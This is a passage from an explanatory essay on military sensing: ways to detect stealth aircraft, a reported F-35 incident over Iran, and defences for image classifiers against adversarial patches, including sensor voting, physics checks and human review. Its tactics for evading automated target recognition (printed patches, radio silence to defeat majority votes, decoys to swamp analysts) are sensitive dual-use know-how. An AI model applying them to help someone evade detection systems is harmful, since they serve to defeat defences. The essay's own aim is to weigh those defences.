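Low-frequency radar is one of several ways to detect an aircraft without relying on the echo that stealth weakens. Another is multi-site radar, which puts its receivers far from its transmitter, where they may catch energy that the aircraft's shape has deflected. Its operators have to synchronise the sites precisely, and the geometry changes as the aircraft moves. Passive radar works in a similar way but uses existing radio or television broadcasts instead of its own transmitter. It emits no signal for an anti-radiation missile to follow, but its users can't choose the broadcast signal or where it comes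 from.

Infrared sensors look for heat. This heat travels only one way, so in clear air

infrared detection range ∝ √(heat radiated towards the sensor)

Cutting an aircraft's heat by a factor of 100 would reduce an infrared sensor's range to a tenth, while the same cut in radar cross-section would reduce a radar's range only to about a third. But heat is harder to remove, because an engine has to release it somewhere. The defender's main problems are that clouds block infrared and that the sensor can't measure distance directly.

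The clearest recent case is an F-35, a newer American stealth fighter, that made an emergency landing after flying over Iran in March 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video that they said showed a missile hitting it. NDTV's *F-35 Hit Over Iran?* suggests that the Iranians used passive infrared sensors, as Houthi forces in Yemen had done, but adds that nobody had confirmed which weapon was used. Osborn's *Was a U.S. F-35 "Hit" by Infra-Red Missiles Without Using Radar?* points out that most shoulder-fired missiles reach only 3 to 8 km, while an F-35 can operate above 15 km. The pilot may have been flying low, or the Iranians may have been lucky.

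In September, an inspector general's report to Congress attributed the damage to "enemy fire", according to 林 (2026), in *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損*. This confirms that the aircraft was hit but does not explain how it was detected. FlightGlobal's *US F-35 makes emergency landing after reportedly taking hostile fire over Iran* reports that stealth aircraft had been operating inside Iranian airspace for three weeks when the F-35 was hit. One damaged aircraft in that time suggests that Iran's sensors were not good enough to stop them, although the accounts do not give the number of sorties, so a rate cannot be calculated. They also do not describe how well Iran's low-frequency, multi-site or passive radars performed.

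Stealth slowed the contest over ordinary radar but started another over long-wavelength radar and infrared sensors. The F-117 served for about 15 years before an enemy shot one down, but it spent only a small part of that time in combat.

Stealth was also expensive. By the generals' figures, the aircraft in the stealth force cost an average of $150 million each, compared with $87 million in the force with unguided bombs. The stealth force saved money by sending fewer aircraft. Bombs under a wing reflect radar, so a stealth aircraft has to carry them inside, where there is less room. An aircraft also keeps much the same shape throughout its service, which gives the enemy decades to study it, whereas a jammer's settings can change in hours.

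### Combining sensors

A comparable exit for learned systems would make adversarial examples irrelevant, rather than just making one model harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues favour combining sensors that fail for different reasons. Their hypothetical system uses cameras, synthetic aperture radar and signals intelligence (here, intercepted enemy radio traffic). A printed patch that fools the camera doesn't affect the radar. A metal reflector that confuses the radar software also creates a bright spot in the radar image, which may lead the system's owner to send a camera to check it.

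They tested attacks on each type of sensor separately but not on a combined system, so the benefit of combining sensors is an inference. That benefit also depends on how the system combines the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor detects a real target 90 per cent of the time and reports a false one 5 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A patch cuts the camera's detection rate to 10 per cent.

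| Situation | Two of three must agree | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Target detected, no attack | 97% | 99.9% |
| Target detected, patch against the camera | 83% | 99% |
| Target detected, patch and radio silence | 9% | 91% |
| False alarm | 0.7% | 14% |

A majority vote works well against the patch alone, but if the target's crew also stay off the radio, they usually escape detection without interfering with the radar. Radio silence requires no extra equipment or knowledge of the software. Accepting a detection from any one sensor solves this problem, but it produces about 20 times as many false alarms and lets an enemy plant a decoy by fooling only one sensor.

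In practice, different sensors' errors are not independent. A solid roof, for example, hides a vehicle from both the camera and the radar. Zhang and colleagues warn that a case that is unusual for one sensor may also be unusual for another, so a majority vote among sensors can fail. They also expect a determined enemy to break any system eventually, though doing so would take far more resources. Combining sensors therefore slows the contest but does not end it.

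### Checking a detection against physics

On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

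Zhang and colleagues use the crash to show that several sensors can fail together. But by their own account, the car relied on one sensor at a time instead of combining them, so the crash provides little evidence about voting. It better supports their other recommendation, to keep a continuous record of objects and match each new detection to it, however the classifier labels it. Uber made a similar change, and American accident investigators reported that it would have prevented the collision.

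This simple check relies on physics, because a person in the road doesn't disappear when the label changes. Software can also compare an object's apparent size with its distance, or reject a truck that seems to move at 500 km/h. Such checks should make brief attacks less useful. The system can raise an alarm if a patterned vehicle vanishes from the detector's output in the middle of an open road, but it can't do so for a parked vehicle that it never detected.

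Heat-seeking missiles used similar rules to reject flares, and flare makers learned to design flares that passed. A plywood howitzer of the right size, in a plausible place, would also pass most checks on size and movement. The checks start a new contest, but it suits engineers better because they wrote the rules and can adjust them.

### Keeping a person, or leaving out the classifier

In the imagined system, people review every detection before anyone acts on it. This protects against a pattern that makes a bus look like a tank to software but not to a person, though it doesn't help with targets the software misses.

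An enemy can also use decoys to overload the analysts who check the software's detections. If they can check 500 a day, they can keep up with software that produces 400. But if decoys add another 1,600, the analysts can check only a quarter of the total, and most of the real targets wait to be checked along with the false ones. Zhang and colleagues think the owner might eventually have to ignore the software, although the decoys would also supply examples for retraining it.

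Requiring a person to confirm an attack drone's target in the final seconds would slow the contest over false targets. But it would also reopen the older contest over jamming, which would become effective again because the person can confirm the target only if the link still works. A fibre-optic cable avoids this problem, but only as far as it reaches.

Leaving out the classifier is the only one of these options that removes the attack completely. If a pilot watches the video and steers by hand, there is no model for an adversarial pattern to fool. Replacing a neural network with rules written by engineers is a less reliable defense. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that changes to an image's pixels also misled systems built on hand-designed features, and Soviet flares defeated the AIM-9P missile's hand-written rules.

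An owner who gives up the classifier can search fewer images. The RAND scenario assumes that people can examine only a small share of the incoming images, and radar images need specially trained analysts. A jammer with a digital memory could also add false objects to a radar image that would mislead an analyst as well as a program, so an enemy who had one would have little reason to design an attack that worked only on software. Giving up the classifier ends the contest over adversarial examples but not the older one over camouflage and decoys. Relying on people may be worthwhile for a few important targets that they have time to study, but they can't replace software that searches thousands of images a day.
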